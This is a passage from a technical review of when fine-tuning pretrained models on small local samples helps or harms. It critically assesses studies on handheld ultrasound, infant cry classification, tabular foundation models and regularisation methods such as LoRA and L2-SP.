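The researchers had 28 handheld images on which someone had traced the skull by hand. For ten of them the hospital record clearly did not match the image, so they tested on the other 18 patients but kept all 28 images for training. In a leave-one-out design, they set aside one of the 18 patients, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the source model on 2, 4, 8, 16 or 27 of the remaining images, and used it to measure that patient's head. They repeated this for each of the 18 patients, with five runs at each training size. Size 0 is the unmodified source model.

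Every run lasted 600 training steps, so the network processed each image 600 times when there were two images and about 180 times when there were 27.

| Training images | Error against hospital record (mm) | Error against tracing (mm) | Errors above 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.06 | 9.49 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 18.38 | 11.79 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 17.94 | 10.59 | 7.8% |
| 8 | 16.93 | 9.53 | 6.7% |
| 16 | 15.69 | 9.53 | 4.4% |
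| 27 | 16.00 | 8.67 | 3.3% |

The first row shows 17.06 mm instead of 16.12 mm because these experiments used a simpler way of fitting the images to the network.

Fine-tuning on two images made the model worse. Its error against the tracings rose by 2.31 mm (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 3.66, $p = 0.0022$). This increase would remain significant after correcting for all ten possible comparisons with the source model (five sample sizes, two references). The error against the hospital record rose by 1.32 mm, which could be chance ($p = 0.139$).

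The error against the record fell by about 0.75 mm each time the number of images doubled ($p = 0.0045$). But this trend only compares fine-tuned models with one another, and much of the improvement was recovery from the damage done by fine-tuning on fewer images. Against the tracings, 8 or 16 images only returned the error to about its level before fine-tuning. Against the record, the largest gain over the source model was 1.37 mm, with 16 images (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 3.25). No sample size gave a significant improvement over the source model.

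The 600 training steps may explain part of the harm, since many steps on a small sample fit the model too closely to it. Gao and colleagues chose the learning rate by comparing three, but only with 27 images. Fewer steps or a lower rate might have made training on two images less harmful, so the result may not hold for other training settings. The study also has no model trained only on target images, so it can't show negative transfer.

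### What 18 patients can show

The confidence interval for fine-tuning on 16 images runs from half a millimetre worse to more than 3 mm better. Fine-tuning on so few images could therefore still be useful, since an improvement of 3 mm would remove nearly a fifth of the error, but a much larger gain is unlikely. Gao and colleagues estimate that they could have detected an improvement of about 3 mm, and that confirming one of 1.37 mm would take about 60 patients.

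Errors above 40 mm are even harder to interpret. The source model made an error this large in one of the 18 patients. The models fine-tuned on two images did so in nine of 90 predictions, and those fine-tuned on 27 images did so in three of 90. Each set of 90 predictions covers the same 18 patients, so one or two difficult patients could account for most of the change.

The hospital record is also an imprecise reference. It differed from the hand tracings by 10.44 mm on average, so a model that reproduced the tracings perfectly would still appear wrong by about 10 mm, and fine-tuning could have removed at most about 6.6 of the original 17.06 mm. The tracings are a more precise reference, which helps explain why the harm from fine-tuning on two images was significant only when measured against them. However, the non-expert who drew them could see the hospital measurement, so they may agree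 with the record more than independent tracings would.

The results of fine-tuning also depended on chance. With 27 images, the five runs for each patient used the same training images and differed only in the random choices made during training, yet their measurements of the same head spanned 5.72 mm on average. That is about five times the average gain from fine-tuning on those images. With two images, the choice of images also varied between runs, and the average span was 19.64 mm.

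### Correcting one number

For ten patients, the sonographer had also measured the head directly on the handheld image. The source model's measurement was smaller in every case, by a fairly consistent amount that averaged 8.12 mm. Gao and colleagues therefore tried adding a constant to the model's output, estimated for each patient from the other nine. The average disagreement with the sonographer fell from 8.12 to 3.49 mm ($p = 0.0053$), which is about the same as the disagreement between one sonographer's repeated measurements of the same image.

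This resembles re-estimating only the intercept of a risk score, and it works when the error is nearly the same for everyone. The model's errors against the hospital record went in both directions, and there the same kind of correction increased the error from 15.74 to 17.43 mm.

The researchers thought of this correction after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new patients. They also don't report how the fine-tuned models compared with the sonographer's measurements, so it's unclear whether the constant did better than fine-tuning when judged against those measurements.

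Preparing the images properly made a bigger difference than either method. The handheld images are tall and the hospital images are wide. Preserving the handheld images' proportions, instead of squeezing them into the hospital format, cut the error from 49.45 mm to 16.12 mm. A clinic that squeezed its images and then fine-tuned could easily credit the training with solving a problem that needed no training data to fix.

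### How often a few labelled images do harm

Gu and colleagues moved many models between sites, so their results give a rough estimate of how often fine-tuning makes a classifier worse. With 12 labelled images per site (18 for one task), fine-tuning all of a classifier's parameters lowered its AUROC in 10 of 13 cases, and the mean fell from 0.810 to 0.712. One model's AUROC fell by 0.510, which left it no better than chance, since no source model had scored above 0.988. Training only the last layer lowered the AUROC in six cases, by at most 0.067, and raised the mean to 0.846.

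The segmentation results use the Dice score, which is 0 when the predicted region and the true one don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly. Retraining the last 40% of each network's layers on one labelled image lowered the score for seven of ten models. With five or 20 labelled images, only one model's score fell.

A heart model's Dice score fell from 0.842 to 0.468 after fine-tuning on one image, but was 0.836 after fine-tuning on five. A liver model started at 0.089 because it had learned from CT scans and the new images were MRI, and its score rose to 0.604 with five images. These results fit the prediction that harm is most likely when the source model is good and the sample is tiny.

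These counts come from single runs, and a different set of 12 images could change them. The segmentation results may also be too favourable to fine-tuning, because images from the same patient could appear in both the training pool and the test set.

### Infant cries

Recordings raise similar problems. In *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, Wu (2027) compared three public collections of babies' cries with labels such as hunger or pain. Wu extracted features from each recording in five ways, four of which used pretrained audio networks. For each set of features, Wu trained a logistic regression on one collection to separate pain from everything else, then tested it on another. The six ordered pairs of collections and five sets of features gave 30 transfers.

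In 18 of the 30 comparisons (17 according to the abstract), the main analysis found that the transferred model was significantly worse than one trained on the target collection. Wu calls this negative transfer, but the transferred models were unmodified source models, with no training on target recordings. The results therefore show that the target-only model was often the stronger baseline, but not whether fine-tuning would have helped or hurt.

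The scores in this study are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. Some pairs of collections gave very different results in the two directions. With features from wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on speech, the scores for CryClass and the crowdsourced donateacry collection were:

| Training collection | Tested on CryClass | Tested on donateacry |
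|---|---|---|
| CryClass | 0.736 | 0.786 |
| donateacry | 0.590 | 0.571 |

Training on CryClass gave better results on donateacry than training on donateacry's own recordings, while training on donateacry gave worse results on CryClass than training on CryClass itself. CryClass is larger, but its advantage remained when Wu tested three of the networks with equal numbers of training clips. The advantage appeared with all five sets of features, though it was not statistically significant for any one of them.

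Different labelling habits may account for some of the failures. Wu found 349 groups of identical recordings that were labelled differently in different collections, and 292 of the disagreements were about whether the baby was hungry. Wu removed the duplicates before testing the transfers, but the labels on the remaining clips may still reflect the same habits. A model that learned how one collection was labelled would then make mistakes on another even if the cries sounded the same.

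### The same clips with different seeds

In a separate experiment that did use target labels, Wu fine-tuned the whole wav2vec 2.0 network on 541 clips from CryClass, three times with different seeds. The scores were 0.70, 0.27 and 0.38. A model that gave every clip the rarer label would score about 0.27, and one that gave every clip the more common label would score about 0.38. So two of the three fine-tuned models had probably stopped distinguishing the cries.

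A logistic regression on the unchanged network's features scored 0.736, better than any of the three runs. Wu then froze the network's first layers and cut the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$. Fine-tuning now averaged 0.822, with a standard deviation of 0.022 between seeds. Wu added this version only after seeing the first one fail.

A shortage of clips doesn't explain the failure. With only ten clips per class, the original recipe scored 0.688 and varied little between seeds, perhaps because training made a limited number of passes through the data, so fewer clips meant fewer steps. But a recipe that works for one sample size can fail at another. The gentler recipe, unlike the original, did poorly with few clips, averaging 0.493 with ten per class, while logistic regression on the unchanged features averaged 0.668.

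These results don't fit either definition of harm, because wav2vec 2.0 can't classify cries before fine-tuning and Wu didn't train the same network from a random start. But they suggest that some of the harm Gu and colleagues found may be due to the learning rate and not just to having 12 images. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned whole classifiers at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, ten times the rate that failed for Wu, though their networks were different.

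### Where local training helped

Fine-tuning gave better results in a study of antibiotic resistance. Hospital laboratories identify bacteria with a mass spectrometer, which produces a pattern of molecular masses called a spectrum. In *An antimicrobial drug recommender system using MALDI-TOF MS and dual-branch neural networks*, De Waele, Menschaert and Waegeman (2024) trained a network on 28,331 spectra from a hospital in Basel to predict which drugs would work. At three other hospitals, they fine-tuned the network on up to 1,000 local spectra and trained the same kind of network from scratch on the same data.

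The fine-tuned networks were generally better, including with fewer spectra. This is a fair test for negative transfer, and there was little sign of it. The comparison can't rule out harmful adaptation, though, because it leaves out the unmodified Basel model.

A thousand spectra is also a larger sample than it sounds, because it supplies roughly 12,000 labels. Laboratories test each bacterium against several drugs, and the three hospitals had about 12 results per spectrum. Much of the task may transfer easily between hospitals. In the Basel data, looking up how often each species resisted each drug ranked drugs for a patient almost as well as the network did (0.868 against 0.894). Species differ in their resistance in similar ways everywhere, which would make Basel a good source for other hospitals.

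Cai, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the other baseline in *Impact of localized fine tuning in the performance of segmentation and classification*. They started with networks that outline lung nodules on CT scans and classify them as benign or malignant. For each of two new datasets, they replaced half of the 880 public training nodules with 440 local ones and trained again. The classifier's AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.851 on the first dataset ($p = 0.011$) and from 0.668 to 0.724 on the second ($p = 0.096$). The Dice score for outlining nodules rose from 0.444 to 0.593 on the first and from 0.486 to 0.601 on the second.

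The local training sets were far larger than those in the ultrasound study, and the 440 public nodules that remained would have limited overfitting to the local ones. This approach needs the source data, so a hospital that receives only a finished model can't use it. Cai and colleagues didn't train a model on the local nodules alone, so some or all of the gain might have been possible without the public data.

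Fine-tuning can also help with very small samples, as Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*. Their network recognises which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows, such as the head or the thigh bone. They trained it in Spain and fine-tuned its last four layers on 2 to 12 patients from each of five African countries. Performance peaked at about four to six patients. In Malawi, the fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.933 for a network trained without the Spanish model. Fine-tuning also did better in the other four countries. Across the five countries, the fine-tuned networks recognised more images correctly than the unmodified Spanish one.

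This result is more consistent with the handheld study than it seems. Each African patient contributed three or four images, so four to six patients supplied roughly 12 to 24 images, and Gao and colleagues also had their best result against the hospital record with 16. Telling a head from a thigh bone is also easier than measuring a head to the nearest few millimetres. The near-perfect scores may be too high, because the test sets had only about a dozen patients per country and the researchers filled missing categories with Spanish images.

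A large target sample doesn't always make up for a poorly chosen source. In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) fine-tuned networks on 75,312 chest X-rays. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs reached an average AUROC of 0.778. Further pretraining on chest CT scans before fine-tuning lowered this to 0.761, while using X-rays from another hospital instead raised it to 0.804. The network with CT pretraining still did far better than one trained on the X-rays from random initial weights, which scored 0.648.

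## Does fine-tuning a pretrained tabular model on a small table make it worse?

The small hospital's 120 cases form a table, with one row per patient and one column per measurement. The hospital could give this table to a tabular foundation model, the kind of pretrained network that Ebrahim compared with logistic regression. He left the networks' weights unchanged, but a hospital can also fine-tune the model on its own rows. Fine-tuning on small tables has often made the model worse, even when the training and test patients came from the same population.

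### Predicting with fixed weights

To predict a new patient's risk, the hospital gives the model the rows of all 120 past patients with their outcomes, plus the new patient's row with the outcome missing. The model processes the rows together in a single pass and outputs a probability for the missing outcome, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context prediction, and the labelled rows are the context.

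The network acquires this ability in pretraining. A program simulates a table and hides some of the outcomes. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the hidden outcomes from the rows whose outcomes are still visible. After a great many tables, the network has learned a general procedure for predicting from labelled rows.

Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, believe that this procedure is largely retrieval, in which a good model finds the labelled rows most relevant to the new one and combines their outcomes well. For a frail 85-year-old, the model would give most weight to the outcomes of similar patients. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on the labelled rows in the context. Zeldes (2026), in *Closing the Context Gap*, notes that these models perform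 substantially worse when given fewer labelled rows.

This changes what fine-tuning can add. Let $\theta$ be the pretrained weights, $D$ the 120 labelled cases, and $\theta_D$ the weights after fine-tuning on those cases. The predictions for a new patient $x$ then depend on the following:

| | Unmodified | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source model | $p_{\theta}(y \mid x)$ | $p_{\theta_D}(y \mid x)$ |
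| Tabular foundation model | $p_{\theta}(y \mid x, D)$ | $p_{\theta_D}(y \mid x, D)$ |

An unmodified tabular foundation model already uses all 120 local cases, whereas an ordinary source model uses none of them until someone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning the foundation model therefore uses the same cases a second time, and can only help if the pretrained procedure was using them poorly. This makes the unmodified model a much harder baseline to beat than the university hospital's model was. If its pretraining tables were all simulated, the local patients are also the only real patients whose data inform its predictions.

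*TabICLv2* (2026) reports a test that gives an idea of how hard this baseline is to beat. With only 16 labelled rows from each of 220 tables, the unmodified TabICLv2 model outperformed boosted trees and every other traditional method tested, although its pretraining included no tables with fewer than 300 training rows. All the methods ran with default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

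Most of the fine-tuning results below come from earlier versions of these models, which have since improved. Recent models include Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and Mitra-v2, which Amazon describes in its *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026). Amazon has also released code for fine-tuning Mitra-v2. The newer *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) says that the strongest models now rank well ahead of tuned boosted trees on two broad collections of real tables.

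### Three ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction to it,

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers, while a correction with $r=8$ has 8,192, or about 3% as many.

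Episodic fine-tuning, also known as meta-learning, repeats the pretraining procedure on the local table. Each step might draw 48 patients at random as context and 32 others as test cases, then adjust the weights to better predict the 32 outcomes from the 48 labelled rows. This is meant to preserve the network's ability to predict from context. It can update every weight or only a LoRA correction. With only 120 patients, however, the same people are drawn repeatedly, so the network could memorize their outcomes in its weights instead of inferring them from the context.

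### Accuracy on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows

Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) built TabTune, a software library for fine-tuning these models, and used it to compare the methods on three public collections of tabular datasets. The table gives average accuracy on the datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows.

| Model | Unmodified | Full | Full, episodic | LoRA | LoRA, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
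| TabICL | 0.830 | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.752 |
| OrionBiX | 0.833 | 0.716 | 0.815 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
| OrionMSP | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| TabPFN 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.834 | – | – |
| TabDPT | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.819 |

Full fine-tuning lowered TabICL's accuracy by 15.6 points, nearly a fifth of its original accuracy. OrionBiX lost 11.7 points, or 14%, slightly less than the "more than 15%" that Tanna and colleagues report for both models. TabPFN lost only 1.1 points. XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, scored 0.817; TabICL was more accurate than that before fine-tuning and far less accurate afterwards.

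Only three of the 18 fine-tuned versions improved on the unmodified model, and the largest gain was 0.7 points. Each of the other 15 did worse on average, though many by about a point or less.

In all three collections, TabPFN's accuracy fell after full fine-tuning, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Tanna and colleagues say that TabPFN benefits most from full fine-tuning, because it ranked first among the fully fine-tuned models. But that ranking doesn't account for each model's accuracy before fine-tuning, and TabPFN ranked first because the other models fell further or had started lower.

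The medical tables are an exception. TabPFN's accuracy on them rose from 0.798 to 0.809 with full fine-tuning and to 0.813 with episodic fine-tuning. TabICL, OrionBiX and OrionMSP each lost between 5 and 7 points with full fine-tuning. These averages combine small and large medical tables, so they are weak evidence about how fine-tuning would work for a hospital with 120 patients.

The TabTune results are probably better evidence about TabTune's training settings than about small samples. Tanna and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting on a small sample, but TabICL and OrionBiX lost even more on tables with over 10,000 rows, about 21 and 20 points. If a shortage of rows were the main cause, the losses should have shrunk as tables grew. A larger table means more training steps in each pass through the data, so a learning rate that is too high can do more damage. Wu's infant-cry network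 may have failed for the same reason.

The TabTune software may also have had faults. A sixth model, the original Mitra, had an average accuracy of only 0.43 on the small tables before any fine-tuning, about half that of the others. Yet *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Bühler, Purucker and Hutter, 2026) describes Mitra as having achieved state-of-the-art results on another collection. TabTune probably mishandled Mitra, and it may have mishandled other models in less obvious ways.

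Tanna and colleagues also built two of the models they compared, OrionMSP and OrionBiX. Favouritism can't explain the losses, since OrionBiX did nearly as badly as TabICL, but OrionMSP's good results need confirmation from another group.

### Calibration after fine-tuning

In a follow-up, *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026) discuss how fine-tuning affects calibration. They measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and average the gaps. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

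| Model and collection | Unmodified | Full, episodic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL, TabZilla (27 tables) | 0.037 | 0.203 | 0.153 |
| TabICL, OpenML-CC18 (63 tables) | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.116 |
| TabICL, TALENT (155 tables) | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| TabPFN, TabZilla | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.047 |

After episodic fine-tuning, TabICL's confidence on the TabZilla tables was off by 20 percentage points on average, while TabPFN's calibration hardly changed. TabICL's accuracy on those tables also fell, from 0.873 to 0.696, so the failure was not limited to calibration. On the two larger collections, episodic fine-tuning damaged TabICL's calibration much less than full fine-tuning did.

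Tanna and colleagues' figures can't support their conclusion that LoRA gives more stable calibration than full fine-tuning. For every model, the calibration results with and without LoRA match to four decimal places, almost certainly because someone copied the wrong numbers into the table. The follow-up also reuses calibration results from the TabTune paper, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

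Damage to calibration would be especially harmful for a small hospital, because it could cancel the one clear advantage Ebrahim found for these models in small samples, and recalibrating on few patients might not restore that advantage.

### Weak models gain and strong ones lose

The quality of the starting model seems to matter a lot. In *KnowsTFM*, Koloski, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on 42 tables of gene-activity measurements from cancer research, using 100 genes from each. Eight were tiny models they had pretrained briefly themselves. The other two were TabICLv2 and TabPFN v2.6, which other groups had pretrained on a far larger scale. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class so that a common class doesn't dominate.

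| | Unmodified | Full, episodic | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tiny models, average | 0.501 | 0.741 | 0.751 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.857 |

Fine-tuning raised the tiny models' average score by 24 points but lowered TabICLv2's by 0.9 points and TabPFN's by 3.0 points. The tiny models were probably doing little better than guessing beforehand, so almost any training on the local rows would have helped. Even after fine-tuning, they scored well below the unmodified large models, so a hospital would have done best to use a large model without fine-tuning it.

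The same pattern appeared on 13 tables from other fields. Two of the tiny models rose from an average of 0.411 to 0.718, while TabICLv2 fell from 0.763 to 0.743 and TabPFN from 0.764 to 0.750.

Koloski and colleagues also tried a method that restricts or strengthens the connections between columns according to a database of known relations between genes. It trains only a LoRA correction and a few extra parameters. This raised the tiny models' average on the gene tables to 0.768, but TabICLv2 and TabPFN still did worse than their unmodified versions. On the 13 general tables, they replaced the database with relations proposed by a language model, and TabPFN's score fell from 0.764 to 0.408. The proposed relations were sparse, so the method probably blocked useful connections.

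Koloski and colleagues suggest that the large models already contain broad knowledge of how tables behave, and that training on one small table disturbs it. This fits the linear example's prediction for a good model and a small sample. But the training settings may also have been unsuitable for the large models. The gene experiments used default settings, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that a better choice might reduce the losses. TabICLv2's loss of 0.9 points is small enough that better settings or different random seeds could have erased it.

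### Too few rows to know when to stop

Koloski and colleagues used early stopping to avoid training for too long. They held out a fifth of the training rows as a validation set and stopped when performance on it no longer improved. The large models still got worse. Bühler and colleagues studied why early stopping works so poorly on small tables.

They fine-tuned Mitra on 33 tables, each divided in ten different ways, with at most 600 rows for training and 200 for validation. This should have been a favourable test, because Mitra's developers designed it for fine-tuning and supplied good default settings. Bühler and colleagues expressed each result as a percentage change from the unmodified model's AUROC:

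$$100 \times \left(\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{unmodified}}} - 1\right)$$

Fine-tuning changed the AUROC by a median of +0.10%, which would raise a score of 0.800 to 0.8008. The standard deviation was 0.98%, nearly ten times the median gain, so fine-tuning must have lowered the AUROC in a substantial share of cases.

The improvement was much larger on the validation rows than on the test rows, with a median gap of 0.67 percentage points. On some tables, the validation loss had almost no correlation with the test loss, or a negative one. Early stopping compares many versions of the model and keeps the one that does best on the validation rows, and with so few rows, that version does best partly by chance.

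By a rough calculation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 200 validation rows, split evenly between the two outcomes, has a standard error of about 0.03, roughly 40 times the median gain. Comparing two versions on the same rows cancels part of this error, but what remains can easily hide a gain that small.

One method in the study failed in this way. It created extra training tasks by dropping columns from the table and training the model to predict other columns instead of the outcome. It had the best median score of all the methods on the validation rows, but its median change on the test rows was −0.09%, so a hospital relying on the validation score would have chosen one of the worst methods.

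Bühler and colleagues' own method, CausalMixFT, fine-tunes on equal numbers of real and simulated rows. It estimates from the real training rows which columns influence which others, then generates new rows that follow those relations. The median gain was 0.12%, barely more than with standard fine-tuning. The method's main benefit was fewer large changes in either direction, as the standard deviation fell to 0.63%. The gap between validation and test results also fell, to 0.30 points.

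The small hospital would be much worse off than this study. If it held out a fifth of its 120 patients for validation, it would have 24 people, two or three of whom had died. One death more or less could change when training stopped. The unmodified model needs no stopping rule, so it can use all 120 patients as context.

### Tables with different columns

Some methods transfer a model between tables that have no columns in common, such as a bank's customer records and a clinic's diabetes records, in the hope that the network learns something general about how columns relate. *Generalized Context in Cross Attention for Transfer Learning of Disjoint Tabular Data* (Akhter, Kowsar and Samad, 2026) tested this on ten pairs of source and target tables. The five target tables had between 540 and 1,473 rows. Unlike the models above, these networks don't use labelled rows as context, so the usual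 target-only baseline applies again.

The smallest target table, with 540 rows and 39 columns, came from manufacturing. The AUROCs for it were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transformer network trained on the target table alone | 0.677 |
| Pretrained network, fine-tuned directly (two source tables) | 0.827 and 0.825 |
| XGBoost trained on the target table alone | 0.847 |
| Akhter and colleagues' method (two source tables) | 0.862 and 0.850 |

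Direct fine-tuning beat the target-only transformer by a wide margin here and by smaller margins in the other eight pairs, so there was little sign of negative transfer. However, it did worse than XGBoost in six of the ten pairs.

Akhter and colleagues' method copies part of the pretrained network into a new one and keeps that part fixed while the rest learns from the target table. It beat XGBoost on the manufacturing table, but by less than the standard deviation across random splits of the data, which was about 0.04. It also beat direct fine-tuning in most pairs, which suggests that some of what direct fine-tuning carried over was unhelpful.

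The source table may contribute little. For one target, changing the source table altered the AUROC of Akhter and colleagues' method by at most 0.018. The words in the tables mattered far more. These networks use a language model to represent column names and categories, so "blood pressure" has a meaning before training on the table. When the researchers replaced the words with meaningless codes, the AUROC on the manufacturing table fell from about 0.83 to 0.57. The target-only transformer scored well above that, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

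### Does any of this apply to moving between hospitals?

In nearly all of these experiments, the training and test rows came from the same table, so the results apply to fine-tuning a model on a small sample and using it on the same population. They don't cover differences between populations, which are the main reason a hospital would fine-tune.

The university hospital could also fine-tune a tabular foundation model on its own large table and send it to the small hospital, which would supply its 120 cases as context. Overfitting would be less of a concern because the fine-tuning sample would be large, but the new weights might suit the university hospital's patients better than the small hospital's. Experiments on a single table can't show which effect would be stronger.

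Studies that test these models across populations have tended to leave the weights unchanged. *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis* (2026) used TabPFN to identify liver scarring, with labelled rows from Chinese patients and test cases from patients in Malaysia and India. A model with fixed weights can still perform poorly when its labelled rows come from the wrong population, as Ebrahim's stroke and sepsis results showed.

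Three other papers from 2026 cover parts of the problem. *When to Trust a PFN* studies how to detect harmful differences between populations, and one of its 14 datasets is divided by hospital. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* compares methods for handling changes in the mix of subgroups, including a fully fine-tuned TabPFN. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* adapts newer models, including TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, but the smallest table in its main benchmark has 748 rows, about six times the number of patients in the small hospital.

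## Which ways of adapting a model limit the harm?

A hospital can make harmful adaptation less likely by limiting how far its 120 cases move the source model, or make negative transfer less likely by limiting how strongly the source population influences a locally trained model. Most methods do one or the other, so the right choice depends on which baseline is stronger. In the linear example, the unmodified source model was stronger with 120 cases, but the target-only model was stronger with 1,000.

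| Method | What it restricts | Harm it mainly guards against | Needs the source data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the last layer or a low-rank correction | Which parameters change | Harmful adaptation | No |
| Penalise distance from the source weights | How far the parameters move | Harmful adaptation | No |
| Suppress weak features | Reliance on patterns that vary little | Unclear | No |
| Down-weight source cases unlike the local ones | Influence of individual source cases | Negative transfer | Yes |
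| Train a second network beside frozen source features | Dependence on the source features | Negative transfer | No |
| Average source and adapted predictions | How far each prediction moves | Harmful adaptation, in part | No |

### Training fewer parameters

Recalibration is the smallest update, since it re-estimates only one or two numbers. For a neural network, the usual small update is linear probing, which trains only the last layer. LoRA changes more of the network but allows each weight matrix to move in only a few directions.

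Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and training only the last layer both tend to do less damage than full fine-tuning. In Gu and colleagues' tests with 12 labelled images per site, last-layer training harmed fewer classifiers and caused much smaller losses. On small tables, TabICL lost much less accuracy with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. OrionBiX still lost 7.5 points with LoRA, because a low rank limits the number of directions in which the weights can move but not how far they move.

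Although smaller than the rest of the network, the last layer can still have more parameters than the small hospital has patients. If the network produces 512 features, the last layer for a yes-or-no outcome has 513 parameters, about four per patient. With more features than patients, some set of weights will almost always separate the deaths from the survivors perfectly, so continued training pushes the predicted risks towards 0 and 1. The hospital would still need to stop training early or penalise large changes to the weights.

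Freezing the features does not protect against negative transfer. In *REFINE*, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and adapted it to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images. Linear probing, which keeps the features frozen, reached 38.9% accuracy, and LoRA reached 43.1%. A network trained from scratch on the same 4,000 images reached 56.6%.

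The source network was trained on only 10,000 images, so its features were probably much poorer than those of a typical pretrained network. The network trained from scratch also had a different, smaller design, so the comparison doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires isolating the effect of the source data. But a hospital choosing between these models would still have done far better without the source network.

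Adding trainable parameters on top of frozen features doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues adapted a network trained on DVD reviews to electronics reviews by training a small extra network on its features. Making the extra network up to 500 times larger left accuracy at 65% to 66%, while training from scratch gave 68.5%. If the features have lost information that the new task needs, a network trained on them can't recover it.

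One compromise is to train some layers and freeze the rest. People commonly freeze the early layers, because these usually respond to general patterns, while later layers respond to patterns specific to the source task. This isn't always best, since different kinds of shift can affect different layers. *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2026) describes a way to automate the choice. Each block of layers gets a multiplier for its learning rate, with zero meaning frozen. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good multipliers by repeatedly combining and perturbing the best settings found so far.

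Davila and colleagues report that searching over candidate settings gives better accuracy than LoRA across nine image datasets. The small hospital would struggle to use such a search because it would have to score every setting on labelled local cases. With two or three deaths among the patients held out for scoring, the choice of setting would depend heavily on chance.

### Penalising distance from the source weights

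Instead of freezing parameters, a hospital can let them all move and charge for the distance. The best-known penalty of this kind is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". During fine-tuning, it adds the following to the loss on the target cases:

$$\Omega(W) = \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert W_F - W_F^0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\nu}{2}\,\lVert W_G \rVert^2$$

$W_F$ contains the weights of the layers that compute the features, $W_F^0$ contains their values in the source model, and $W_G$ contains the weights of a new last layer. The first term pulls the feature weights towards their source values. The second pulls the new last layer's weights towards zero, because they have no source values. A hospital that predicts the same outcome as the source model could keep the old last layer and pull its weights towards their source values too.

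In linear regression, the penalty has a simple effect. If the loss is half the average squared error, the weight on the target fit in direction $i$ becomes

$$w_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu}$$

where $\lambda_i$ again measures how much the target patients vary in that direction. In the linear example every $\lambda_i$ is 1, so the best penalty is $\mu = V/D$, which is 1.67 with 120 cases. Any $\mu$ above about 0.33 gives a model that beats both baselines. A very strong penalty leaves the source model almost unchanged, so it prevents harmful adaptation but also prevents most of the benefit. A very weak one gives the target-only fit. The hospital can't calculate the best value because it doesn't know $D$.

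In *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, Chen, Wang and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to distinguish breeds of dog and other closely related classes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which pulled all weights weakly towards zero, with L2-SP and DELTA. DELTA penalises changes in the network's features instead of its weights, most heavily for the features that matter most to the new task. The table shows accuracy with 15% of the training images. Its last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning with an added penalty called batch spectral shrinkage.

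| Images | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2-SP | DELTA | With spectral shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 81.1% | 81.4% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Pets | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| Birds | 45.3% | 45.1% | 46.8% | 47.7% |
| Cars | 36.8% | 36.1% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Aircraft | 39.6% | 39.3% | 42.2% | 40.4% |

L2-SP helped slightly with dogs and pets, where the source features already worked well, and did slightly worse with birds, cars and aircraft. One would expect this from a method that ties the model to its source, although every difference was less than a point. DELTA helped with all five sets when data were scarce, but with all the training images it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on four of them, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. As in the linear example, staying close to the source helps when there is little data but hurts when there is plenty.

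### Suppressing weak features

Batch spectral shrinkage addresses a different worry, that a pretrained network brings along features irrelevant to the new task. For each batch of training images, it arranges the features in a matrix with one column per image. A singular value decomposition then breaks the matrix into separate patterns, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the pattern appears in the batch. The method adds a penalty on the $k$ smallest singular values:

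$$L_{\text{bss}} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_{-i}^2$$

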